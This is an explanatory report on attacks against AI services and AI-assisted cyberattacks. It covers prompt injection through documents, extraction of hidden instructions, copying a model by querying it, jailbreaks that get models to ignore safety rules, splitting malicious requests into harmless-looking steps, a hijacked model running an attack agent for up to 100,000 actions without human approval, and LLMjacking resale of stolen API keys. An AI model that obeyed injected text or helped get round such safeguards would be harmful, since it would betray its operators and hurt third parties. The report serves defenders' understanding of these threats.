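# Hacking attacks on AI services, and how generative AI has changed cyberattacks

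## The parts of an AI service that can be attacked, and how attacks are counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures or computer code in answer to a request. Public use of it grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from a very large body of text and answers written requests, called prompts. Companies have since built LLMs into customer support, programming tools and office software. Attackers have followed for two largely unrelated reasons. LLMs can do some of the work of breaking into a computer, and the products built on them have accounts, customer data and expensive hardware worth stealing.

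An AI-enabled attack is an attack on any target in which the attacker uses AI for part of the work, as when a gang has a chatbot write its scam emails to hospital staff. An attack on AI targets an AI service, meaning a product or system that answers requests with an AI model, together with the software, data and accounts around the model. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds a category for defenders who use AI. The two kinds of attack often have different victims, since an AI-enabled attack can hit a dental practice that owns no AI product. A thief who has never used a chatbot can still attack an AI service by stealing the password to a company's AI account.

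In some incidents, an AI service is both the target of an attack and a tool for attacking others. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec was running a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do to it. The honeypot posed as an AI service left open to the internet, and an attacker's program sent it the complete working instructions meant for a live model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the program works. It looks for models that will answer anybody and takes one over to run an agent, which is an AI model that acts over several steps with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The hijacked model chooses each action, and the program's own tools scan the internet, break into other people's systems, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 actions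 without human approval.

This operation has two sets of victims. The model's owner suffers an attack on AI called LLMjacking, which means using someone else's model access or model server without permission and at the owner's expense. The owners of the systems that the agent breaks into suffer an AI-enabled attack, and they may have no connection with the model's owner. Adding up the counts for both kinds of attack will therefore count this operation twice. However, the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec has a record of the plan but not of a break-in. Elzer and colleagues kept their own decoys online for 84 days that same summer and saw nobody use them to attack third parties.

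### One request through a support assistant

A customer might ask the AI support assistant on an online shop's website why a refund has not arrived. The answer takes a few seconds and passes through more systems than the customer would guess.

The first part that can be attacked is the user's account. Someone who logs in with another customer's password can ask the assistant for that customer's orders, address and old complaints.

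The message goes to the shop's application, a fairly ordinary web program that receives requests at a network address called an endpoint. The application adds material that the customer doesn't see, such as instructions on refund policy and descriptions of the available tools. A flaw in this program could expose every customer's conversations to an attacker. Repeated questioning may also reveal the hidden instructions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to assume that users can discover such text and to keep passwords out of it.

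The application reaches the model using an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service billed to the key's owner. A thief who copies the key can use the model for free, and the shop gets the bill. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, notes that attackers who work through a stranger's key or endpoint also stay anonymous and avoid the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts.

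The next part is the model server, the machine that runs the model. The shop may rent it from a provider or run its own with free software such as Ollama. An intruder on the server gains its computing power and may be able to replace the model with a doctored one. Someone who is only allowed to ask the model questions can sometimes copy it. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's in-house attack team queried an internal model, which allocated cloud resources, until they could build a working copy. They searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, then used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

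The model does not have the shop's refund policy, so the application searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model. Anyone who can get a document into that collection, perhaps by attaching it to a complaint, can try to steer the assistant by prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. SC Media reports that when several companies keep documents in one system, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another company's files even though the login controls work.

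The assistant then looks up the payment and issues the refund, which makes it an agent. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An attacker who takes control of the agent or a tool server gains whatever powers the shop gave it, including, in this case, the power to send money.

The shop wrote very little of this itself. The libraries, the plug-ins and probably the model came from outside, and an attacker who slips malicious code into a popular component gets into every company that installs it. This is a supply-chain attack, a break-in through software or a service that the victim gets from someone else. Attackers can also exploit the way the customer's screen displays the reply. Some chat windows automatically fetch any outside image or file that a reply refers to, and Invicti's *OWASP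 LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the OWASP guidance, identifies this as a way to steal data.

The hijacking program that Symantec caught targeted open model servers, company gateways to paid AI accounts, forgotten test systems and MCP servers. A single scanner can find them all because, as Markovic explains, most AI tools share an interface modelled on OpenAI's.

### Two classifications: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

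Security teams commonly use two public catalogues to describe these attacks. They serve different readers.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of break-ins to ordinary computers and networks. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. Release 2026.07 of ATLAS lists 16 tactics in the rough order of an attack, from Reconnaissance to Impact (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending a model questions to full knowledge of its internals, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker tailors an attack to the model, for example by training a copy to practise on. Microsoft's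 exercise used both. Names can change between releases, and Elzer and colleagues list AI Attack Staging as AI Attack Adaptation, so a careful citation gives the release number.

Defenders can use ATLAS to go through an attack and check whether they would notice each step. Testers can use it as a list of techniques to try. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), Feasible means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

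The size of the MITRE ATLAS catalogue is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because much of its growth reflects effort by the people who compile it. MITRE counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and CyberDefenders puts the May 2026 release at about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies to a project with sixteen companies.

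AI-enabled attacks on ordinary targets mostly belong in ATT&CK. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks for people who build software around a model. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. Here are its ten entries, each with last year's rank and an example from the imaginary shop.

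| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | How it might look in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text in a complaint redirects the model |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant reveals another customer's details |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can pay refunds of any size without approval |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A downloaded model or library carries malicious code |
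| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false examples in the training data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A few crafted questions run up an enormous bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a refund rule and applies it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A user extracts the hidden instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search leaks traces of another firm's files |
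| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The chat window fetches a link in the reply without checking it |

Several of these risks don't require an attacker. A model can invent a refund rule, and an employee can leak a customer's data by pasting it into the wrong box, so not every incident that fits the list should be counted as an attack. OWASP has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. Invicti explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor that has tools and memory and whose actions have consequences. Both lists apply to the shop's assistant because it looks things up and also sends money.

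### What the headline figures count

News reports about AI and hacking give large numbers in different units that can't be compared directly. The largest numbers usually count requests, which are single messages sent to an endpoint, and often come from honeypots, or decoys. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of network addresses. Elzer and colleagues, a Danish team, logged 290,887 from only 2,793 addresses. That is about 104 requests per address, compared with a dozen at most for Symantec, but the difference is almost no help in judging which of the two faced more attackers. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one of the Danish team's decoys, more than a fifth of the team's total, while the typical address sent two or three.

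The same study happens to show how much the result can depend on whether one counts requests or addresses. The team ran two kinds of decoy side by side, one that gave fixed answers and one that responded more flexibly. Nearly the same number of addresses visited each kind (1,799 and 1,859), but the fixed-answer decoys received about 203,000 requests, more than twice the roughly 88,000 sent to the flexible ones.

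Honeypots are still good evidence of what strangers try on an open server, because a decoy has no legitimate users. They are weaker evidence of malice, since harmless research scanners such as Shodan and Censys scan every machine they can find, and Elzer and colleagues warn against treating all traffic as hostile. Honeypots also can't show how often the same attempts succeed on real systems. Symantec's honeypot received over 127,000 requests, most of them reconnaissance, trials of stolen keys and probes for configuration files. It captured one set of attack instructions, but there was no victim that it could have observed.

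Grouping requests into sessions removes some of the inflation. The Danish team uses a typical rule, grouping requests from one address with the same software label into a session that ends after thirty minutes without a new request. This rule can still overcount. A scanner that sends a request every 31 minutes produces 46 sessions a day, and an attacker who switches address partway through is counted as two visitors. Attackers do switch addresses. For example, a day after Symantec's honeypot received the agent's instructions, a second request arrived from a different address with a script for installing mining software.

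Detections come from company telemetry, the records that a security firm's products or an AI provider's systems collect in normal use. For example, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. A percentage is better than a raw total here, since it does not rise merely because customers send more prompts. It can still rise because the company improved its detector or signed up customers whom attackers prefer. Check Point interprets the increase as a sign of more indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide text in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Check Point's reason is that such text tends to be long, which is reasonable, but the figure is not a direct count of indirect prompt injections.

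AI providers can observe what attackers do on their services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied accounts it had caught misusing them and counted 13,873 actions across 482 ATT&CK techniques. These data record attackers' work unusually directly, but they cover only the users Anthropic identified on its own service, and a count of actions cannot be converted into a count of victims. AI-enabled attacks are especially hard to count because, as Check Point Research observes, the use of AI often leaves no trace in the finished malware. Sophos (2026), another security vendor, concludes that such attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove directly. This is likely true, but it also means that nobody can say how much more common they are.

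A count of vulnerabilities is a count of flaws that attackers could use. The usual unit is the CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-63389, for example, is a flaw in Ollama, which does not check the identity of callers. Elzer and colleagues cite a Shodan search that found nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, so this one CVE may describe thousands of exposed machines. Another CVE might describe a flaw that no attacker ever uses. The number of CVEs can jump because software has become worse or because more people are looking for bugs.

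Counts of incidents and victims are closest to what most readers care about. An incident is an event that did harm or could have, and its victims are the people and organisations it harmed. One supply-chain attack can be a single incident with hundreds of victims. The counts come from reports by victims, investigators, regulators and journalists, which can establish how an attack happened and how much damage it did. They leave out attacks that nobody noticed or was willing to talk about.

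For the 2026 OWASP list, the editors checked practitioners' votes against incident data for the first time. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the data for one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger. Invicti says the incidents came from public vulnerability databases. These are built to record flaws in products, so they are a poor source for cases where someone tricked a particular shop's assistant.

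### Totals and rates

Even a perfect count of attacks doesn't show whether a given AI service is in more danger than before, because that also depends on how many services there are. Suppose companies run 1,000 AI assistants one year and 4,000 the next, while attacks rise from 200 to 600. Suppose also that security firms' sensors catch half of the attacks in the first year and, after an upgrade, all of them in the second. Recorded attacks would rise from 100 to 600, even though attacks per 1,000 assistants fell from 200 to 150.

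| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants in use | 1,000 | 4,000 | four times as many |
| Actual attacks | 200 | 600 | three times as many |
| Actual attacks per 100 assistants | 20 | 15 | down by a quarter |
| Recorded attacks | 100 | 600 | six times as many |
| Recorded attacks per 100 assistants | 10 | 15 | up by half |

Attacks tripled, so a police unit that investigates them has three times the work. But deployments quadrupled, so the rate of attacks per deployment fell by 25% and the average assistant is safer. In the last two rows, better sensors make the threefold rise in attacks look sixfold, which a security firm could honestly report, and make the rate appear to rise although it fell.

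Calculating a real attack rate requires knowing the number of deployments, which is hard to establish. For Ollama servers, there are at least two possible counts. Elzer and colleagues compare the nearly 20,000 in the Shodan search with the 152,137 that a study by Xu and others found over 362 days. The larger count is a cumulative total that includes servers online for only part of the year. For the same number of attacks, the smaller count gives a rate more than seven times higher than the larger one does.

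## 2022 to early 2024: Early fears and the first attacks on chatbots

Soon after ChatGPT's release, many people predicted that it would help hackers with phishing (tricking people into clicking a link or giving away a password) and write malware for people who couldn't write their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) roughly estimated both effects in January 2024, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It expected novices to gain most in phishing, because an LLM removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often give a fake email away. The malware forecast is less clear, because the report's table gives novices a moderate gain while its text predicts that any gain will go to attackers who are already capable.

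Hamin and Scott (2024) tested the second prediction on beginners in *Hacking with AI*, a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council. In June 2023 they gave four people, three of whom had never coded, a week of online hacking puzzles to solve with either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped them get to working code faster, but it also made things up, which was hard for beginners to notice. Its safety rules made it less useful when they asked how to carry out a hack, although they found ways around the rules. The sample was tiny, and solving puzzles designed for learners is very different from breaking into a company's network.

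Very little of what forecasters feared appears in the record of attacks from 2023. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks in which the attackers used AI, has five entries for that year. All five involve faked voices or faces, such as a cloned voice in a sham kidnapping and a swapped face on a video call, and the database lists only one as confirmed. However, a phishing email written by a chatbot looks like one written by a competent person, so chatbots could have improved phishing a great deal without the database showing it.

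### The ChatGPT data exposure and the stolen logins

In March 2023 a bug, not an attack, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, which traces the bug to redis-py, an open-source software library.

ChatGPT kept users' details in a fast temporary store to avoid searching its main database at every request. Requests to the store shared a pool of connections, and each connection normally returned to the pool after delivering an answer. If the system cancelled a request after sending it but before the answer arrived, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the type the new request expected, and ChatGPT showed one customer's details to another. The bug became a real problem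 at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a burst of cancellations.

Over the next nine hours the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active. These included names, addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. The leak did not involve the language model, and an online shop that used the same library in the same way could have had the same problem.

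The stolen logins came from users' own computers. Group-IB (2023), a security company based in Singapore, searched data on sale in criminal markets between June 2022 and May 2023 and found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins. The malware, called an info-stealer, copies whatever a browser has saved, including passwords, card details and browsing history, and sends it to the criminals who run it. It indiscriminately infects as many machines as it can, so most of the thieves probably weren't looking for ChatGPT accounts.

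The logins were still valuable because ChatGPT saved conversations by default, so a thief who logged in could read any code or confidential letters that an employee had pasted into it. Some buyers wanted to use the model itself, and from 2024 selling that access became a separate trade. Group-IB recommends a second check at login, such as a code sent to the user's phone. This stops a thief who has only the password, but info-stealers also copy cookies, which can let a thief into a session that has already passed the check.

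Group-IB later counted more than 130,000 infected machines with ChatGPT access between June and October 2023, 36% more than in the previous five months, according to the news agency AAP. That implies about 96,000 for January to May. If Group-IB counted both periods in the same way, nearly all of its first total came from the last five months of the year it covered. The rate per user may not have risen, because ChatGPT was gaining users very quickly.

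### Floods of traffic

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable by sending it more traffic than it can handle. Attackers usually send the traffic from a botnet, a large collection of hijacked devices such as cameras and home routers. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, and blocking a few addresses won't stop it.

The crudest method is to flood the victim's internet connection with junk traffic. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, estimates in its report on the first half of the year that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website. Many home connections carry more than that. Over 90% of the attacks on networks that Cloudflare stopped in that period ended within ten minutes, but even a short attack can cause faults that last for hours.

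Attackers can also send requests that look like a customer's, and chatbots are especially vulnerable to this. An ordinary website can answer many requests with a copy of a page it already has. A chatbot has to generate each new answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece takes another pass through a very large model on expensive hardware. The attacker only has to send a short message. Suppose a server can generate 50 answers at once and each takes ten seconds. Five requests a second, which any laptop can send, would keep it completely busy.

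Real services have many servers and limit how much each user can request, so an attacker needs many accounts or IP addresses. Hiring a botnet is a cheap way to get the addresses. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) say that part of Aisuru, a botnet of perhaps one to four million devices, can be hired for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. A service can avoid most of the cost of a flood by rejecting the requests before they reach the model, but it first has to distinguish them from legitimate ones.

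OpenAI had trouble telling an attack from heavy demand in November 2023. ChatGPT and the company's paid interface for programmers began failing around midday Pacific time on 8 November and had problems on and off for about 25 hours. The company's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), records a fix after 38 minutes, then more outages, and only that evening "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". According to The Stack, chief executive Sam Altman had at first blamed unexpectedly high demand for new products. OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT launched, when they took a rush of real users for an attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram and gave OpenAI's support for Israel as its reason. The claim is weak evidence because anyone can take credit for an outage, and OpenAI's log does not identify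 an attacker.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came under attack in January 2025, just as its new R1 model was making it famous. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, dates three waves of DDoS attacks on DeepSeek's API address to 25, 26 and 27 January. *Now Released*, NSFOCUS's later summary of the year's attacks, adds that the attackers targeted the API and chat interfaces at peak hours, when DeepSeek had the least spare capacity.

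XLab, another Chinese security firm, saw attacks from 3 or 4 January onwards. It also saw many attempts to guess passwords, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks* in the state-run Global Times. The headline mentions American IP addresses among the sources, but these are weak evidence of who controls a botnet, because the devices belong to other people. In a second article, *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining*, XLab reported that attack commands sent to the botnets on 30 January had risen more than a hundredfold since the wave two days before, though traffic didn't necessarily rise by as much. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) names the two botnets as RapperBot and HailBot.

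The damage seems to have been moderate. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) reported on 27 January that DeepSeek had limited new sign-ups but existing users could still log in. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) reported several days of disruption. DeepSeek's app was ahead of ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps at the time, so some of the strain may have come from real customers.

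Few figures exist for attacks on AI companies specifically. Yoachimik and Pacheco found that traffic from request floods against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% in September 2025 from the month before. The number of request floods across all of Cloudflare's customers fell by 41% that quarter, so attackers may well have been singling out AI companies. But 347% is the largest increase in the sample, and because the starting level isn't given, it could partly reflect unusually low attack traffic in August.

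Cloudflare's two 2026 reports give no figure for AI companies. Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million of the cruder attacks on networks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. Request floods, which matter more to a chatbot, were roughly flat during 2026. Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion requests in the third quarter, compared with an average of 14.8 trillion per quarter in the first half of the year. Ordering an attack has also become easier. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) reports that some DDoS-for-hire services now let customers describe what they want in plain language.

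Outages alone are poor evidence of attacks. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of one another on 3 September 2026, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure fault, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

### Five state-linked groups on ChatGPT

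In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five government-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's services, and that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Microsoft was already tracking the groups' servers and online identities, so it could pass what it saw to OpenAI, which looked for matching accounts. The table combines information from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), and uses Microsoft's names for the groups.

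| Group | Linked to | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Reading about satellites and radar; simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts to target; text for phishing; reading about known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; app and web code; ways to avoid detection |
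| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools; fixing code; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Much of this was ordinary office work, but some was plainly for attacks, such as an email Crimson Sandstorm wrote to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models and no particularly new techniques. OpenAI concluded that its models gave attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public tools that don't use AI. This was consistent with its earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside experts.

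OpenAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the list of requests supports it. The list is weaker evidence about novices, because these were experienced groups with government backing, who had the least to gain from help with a basic script. The method could also find only groups that Microsoft already knew about, and only on one AI company's services.

### Criminal chatbots

Because the main chatbots refused some requests, criminals began selling chatbots advertised as answering any request. The best known is WormGPT, which had many imitators. Check Point Research concluded in 2026 that this market had peaked and declined. Buyers complained that the products were technically weak, and most customers were low-skilled. WormGPT's reputation suffered further when someone broke into it and exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Cheap new versions still appear, but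 most serious attackers use ordinary commercial models and get around the safety rules, for example by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps.

NETSCOUT found that mentions of malicious AI tools in underground forums had increased, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. They can both be true, because complaints about a tool such as WormGPT also count as mentions.

Check Point's study of The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang with over 330 published victims by May 2026, helps explain why specialist products lost out. The gang's members mostly discussed which commercial model had the weakest safety rules, and they preferred Chinese ones. They considered running their own model on stolen data but admitted they didn't know how. Their administrator built a management tool in three days with AI's help, but warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are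 doing".

### How the forecasts of early 2024 turned out

The forecasts got the timing fairly right. The NCSC thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and Hamin and Scott found no evidence that an LLM could carry out several stages of an attack without a person. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI only assisted a human in all 27 cases from 2024, but did some of the attack work itself in 13 of 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of 177 from 2026 (up to 17 November).

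These forecasts were less accurate about where AI would help. The NCSC expected it to give little or no help in moving from one machine to another inside a network, whereas Check Point, citing Anthropic's data, reports that attackers increasingly use AI once they are inside. Hamin and Scott judged LLMs no better than existing tools at finding software flaws, but the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expected AI to make sophisticated attacks on such flaws easier and to favour attackers in the near term. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, but within months investigators were describing intrusions in which agents did most of the work. People still chose the targets in many of these, so the forecast may still prove correct if "fully automated" is read strictly.

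The simpler prediction of 2023, that attackers would use chatbots to write things, still describes most of how they use AI. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) found that most malicious use of AI consisted of producing text, code or media, while people decided whom to attack and when.

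## 2024 to 2026: Stolen access to AI models and its resale

The ChatGPT logins on sale in 2023 gave a thief access to one person's account and old conversations. The owner usually paid a flat subscription or nothing, so a thief who used the model didn't add to the bill. But companies that build products on a model pay for every token (a piece of text about as long as a short word), often with no upper limit, so a thief with a stolen API key can run up a very large bill.

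*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published by the cloud security company Sysdig in May 2024, gave this kind of theft its name. It described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to access AI models. They tried ten hosted AI services, and Sysdig concluded that they meant to sell the access to other criminals. Until then, most discussion of attacks on LLMs had been about deceptive prompts and doctored training data.

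### From a leaked key to a cheap subscription

A thief can steal an API key or take over the cloud account that issues keys. In Sysdig's first case, the thieves broke into a web server that had a known flaw and found cloud credentials on it. Often a programmer has left a key in code on GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, so the thief doesn't need to break in. Google and its incident-response business Mandiant handled a number of these thefts in 2026, and the thieves most commonly got in through exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

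A group that Google calls UNC6993 also used a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the page sent employees to the AI provider's real website and asked them to copy a block of technical text from it and paste it into the fake page. The text contained a token proving that the employee had already logged in, so the thieves didn't need the password or the code from the employee's phone.

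Thieves find exposed keys quickly. When the security company Entro left working Amazon cloud keys on public sites such as GitHub, strangers took 17 minutes on average to start exploring what the keys could reach, according to GBHackers (2025). Researchers at Stony Brook University later hid keys in 300 decoy software packages, and Heaton reports that a bot tried one of the Amazon keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The two figures don't show a change in speed, because the first is an average and the second is a single quick case. The OpenAI keys in the Stony Brook test sat unused for weeks before someone spent the whole balance in less than a day. The researchers think that thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer wanted them.

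The thief next finds out which models the key can reach. Wiz's *llmjacking via laravel exploitation* describes a script that tests stolen credentials on several AI services and lists their permissions without prompting a model. Other thieves request a single-token reply. Antipov (2026) explains in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that this costs almost nothing and causes no jump in activity. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that one victim's detection tools missed whole sweeps of these tests.

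A company that doesn't use AI can still suffer LLMjacking, because the thief may be able to switch on a model in its account. Amazon used to make customers apply for access to particular models, and Wiz's *llmjacking for roleplaying campaign* describes thieves whose program filled in the application with an invented business reason. David reports that in several of the 2026 cases, the victim had never activated the AI service that produced the bill.

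A reseller then uses the stolen keys to offer what looks like a normal subscription. The reseller gives each customer a network address and a made-up key to enter in a chat app or programming tool. Each request goes to the reseller's server, which swaps the made-up key for a stolen one, forwards the request to the real provider and passes back the answer. The server also tracks each customer's usage. When a victim cancels a key, the server can switch to another. Customers never see the stolen keys, so they can't copy them and bypass the reseller.

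Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these resellers transfer stations, and Google calls them LLM mixers. Many run on the same few free programs, which swap keys and bill customers. Truesec, another security firm, mentions one resale operation that involved almost 33,000 IP addresses. That suggests a large network, but it doesn't show how many companies were paying for it.

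Many of the customers are developers who want cheaper access. Others can't buy it directly. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* mentions people AI providers have banned and buyers in countries under sanctions, and Unit 42 found many of the advertisements on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Resellers can read whatever their customers send and may secretly pass the requests to a worse model.

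### Why the bill is often the first sign

When thieves use a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, they are easy to spot because the processors suddenly work much harder. A stolen AI key produces only calls to a model, the same calls that legitimate users make. MSSP Alert notes that legitimate use varies too much from person to person for a simple alarm to work. Business Standard (2026), reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike, lists warning signs such as unfamiliar regions, unusual models and activity outside working hours. These signs appear only when someone looks at many calls together, which probably nobody does at a company that never turned on the AI service.

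According to Unit 42, thieves who take over a privileged account can also remove its spending limits and turn off its alerts and logs. The provider charges for usage at the end of a billing cycle, which may be weeks away. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a thief in one of Google's cases who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls, while checking the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. In Unit 42's experience, victims have little chance of getting the money back.

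### Role-play chatbots and Storm-2139

Investigators can usually see that someone used a stolen key, but not what they used it for. In 2024 the security company Permiso recorded the prompts and answers too. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that the thieves were running a sexual role-play service, in which paying visitors chatted with AI characters. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Permiso suspected a particular website but wasn't certain who ran the service.

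Stolen access also protected this business from the provider's bans. That protection probably mattered more than the money saved to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the group systematically stole API keys from Microsoft's customers to get around safety controls and produce illicit content. The group's own customers got what the sellers of WormGPT had promised, running on a leading commercial model.

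Microsoft sued the group in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in February 2025. Microsoft alleged that some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and customers used them to make images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. A civil lawsuit can't put anyone in prison, and defendants abroad may ignore it, so the seizure probably hurt the group most.

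Sellers later operated more openly. Sysdig describes a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, whose operators scanned for AI servers exposed to the internet, tested how good the access was, and sold it through Telegram and Discord for PayPal or cryptocurrency.

### The arithmetic of a million-dollar bill

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, reports the largest losses on record. According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, victims in finance, retail, technology and transport had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some reached $1 million in total before they cut off the thieves. Google also found that some thieves specialise in breaking in and others in running the resale. Google chose which cases to describe and, as Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*,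 gives no number of incidents and no total loss, so nobody can work out an average.

The best-documented reseller is Jet Night, which sold "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month. In one case Heaton describes, Jet Night used stolen keys to send more than half a million requests in less than eight hours, and the victim was charged almost $1 million. If both figures cover the same eight hours, each request cost about $2. At that price, a customer's $60 would pay for about 30 requests, which a programming agent might make in a few minutes.

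However, the two figures may not belong together. Sugue gives them as separate facts, and if a victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, it would be odd for Google to give "exceeding $100,000" as its headline figure for one day. The price per call is also high compared with other cases.

| Case | Calls | Cost to victims | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst seen by Sysdig, July 2024 | 61,000 to 80,000 in three hours | $24,000 to $30,000 | 30 to 49 cents |
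| Jet Night incident, 2026 | More than 500,000 in under eight hours | Nearly $1 million | About $2, if the figures cover the same period |
| Busy transfer stations, according to Unit 42 | Tens of millions a day | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Less than 10 cents |

The range in the first row comes from two accounts of what seems to be the same burst. AI Incident Database gives 61,000 calls on 11 July, and MSSP Alert gives 80,000. The Jet Night bill probably built up over a longer time and many more calls, so $125,000 an hour is best read as an upper estimate. A price of $2 per call is still possible, because an agent often sends its whole working history with every request, and newer models can be expensive.

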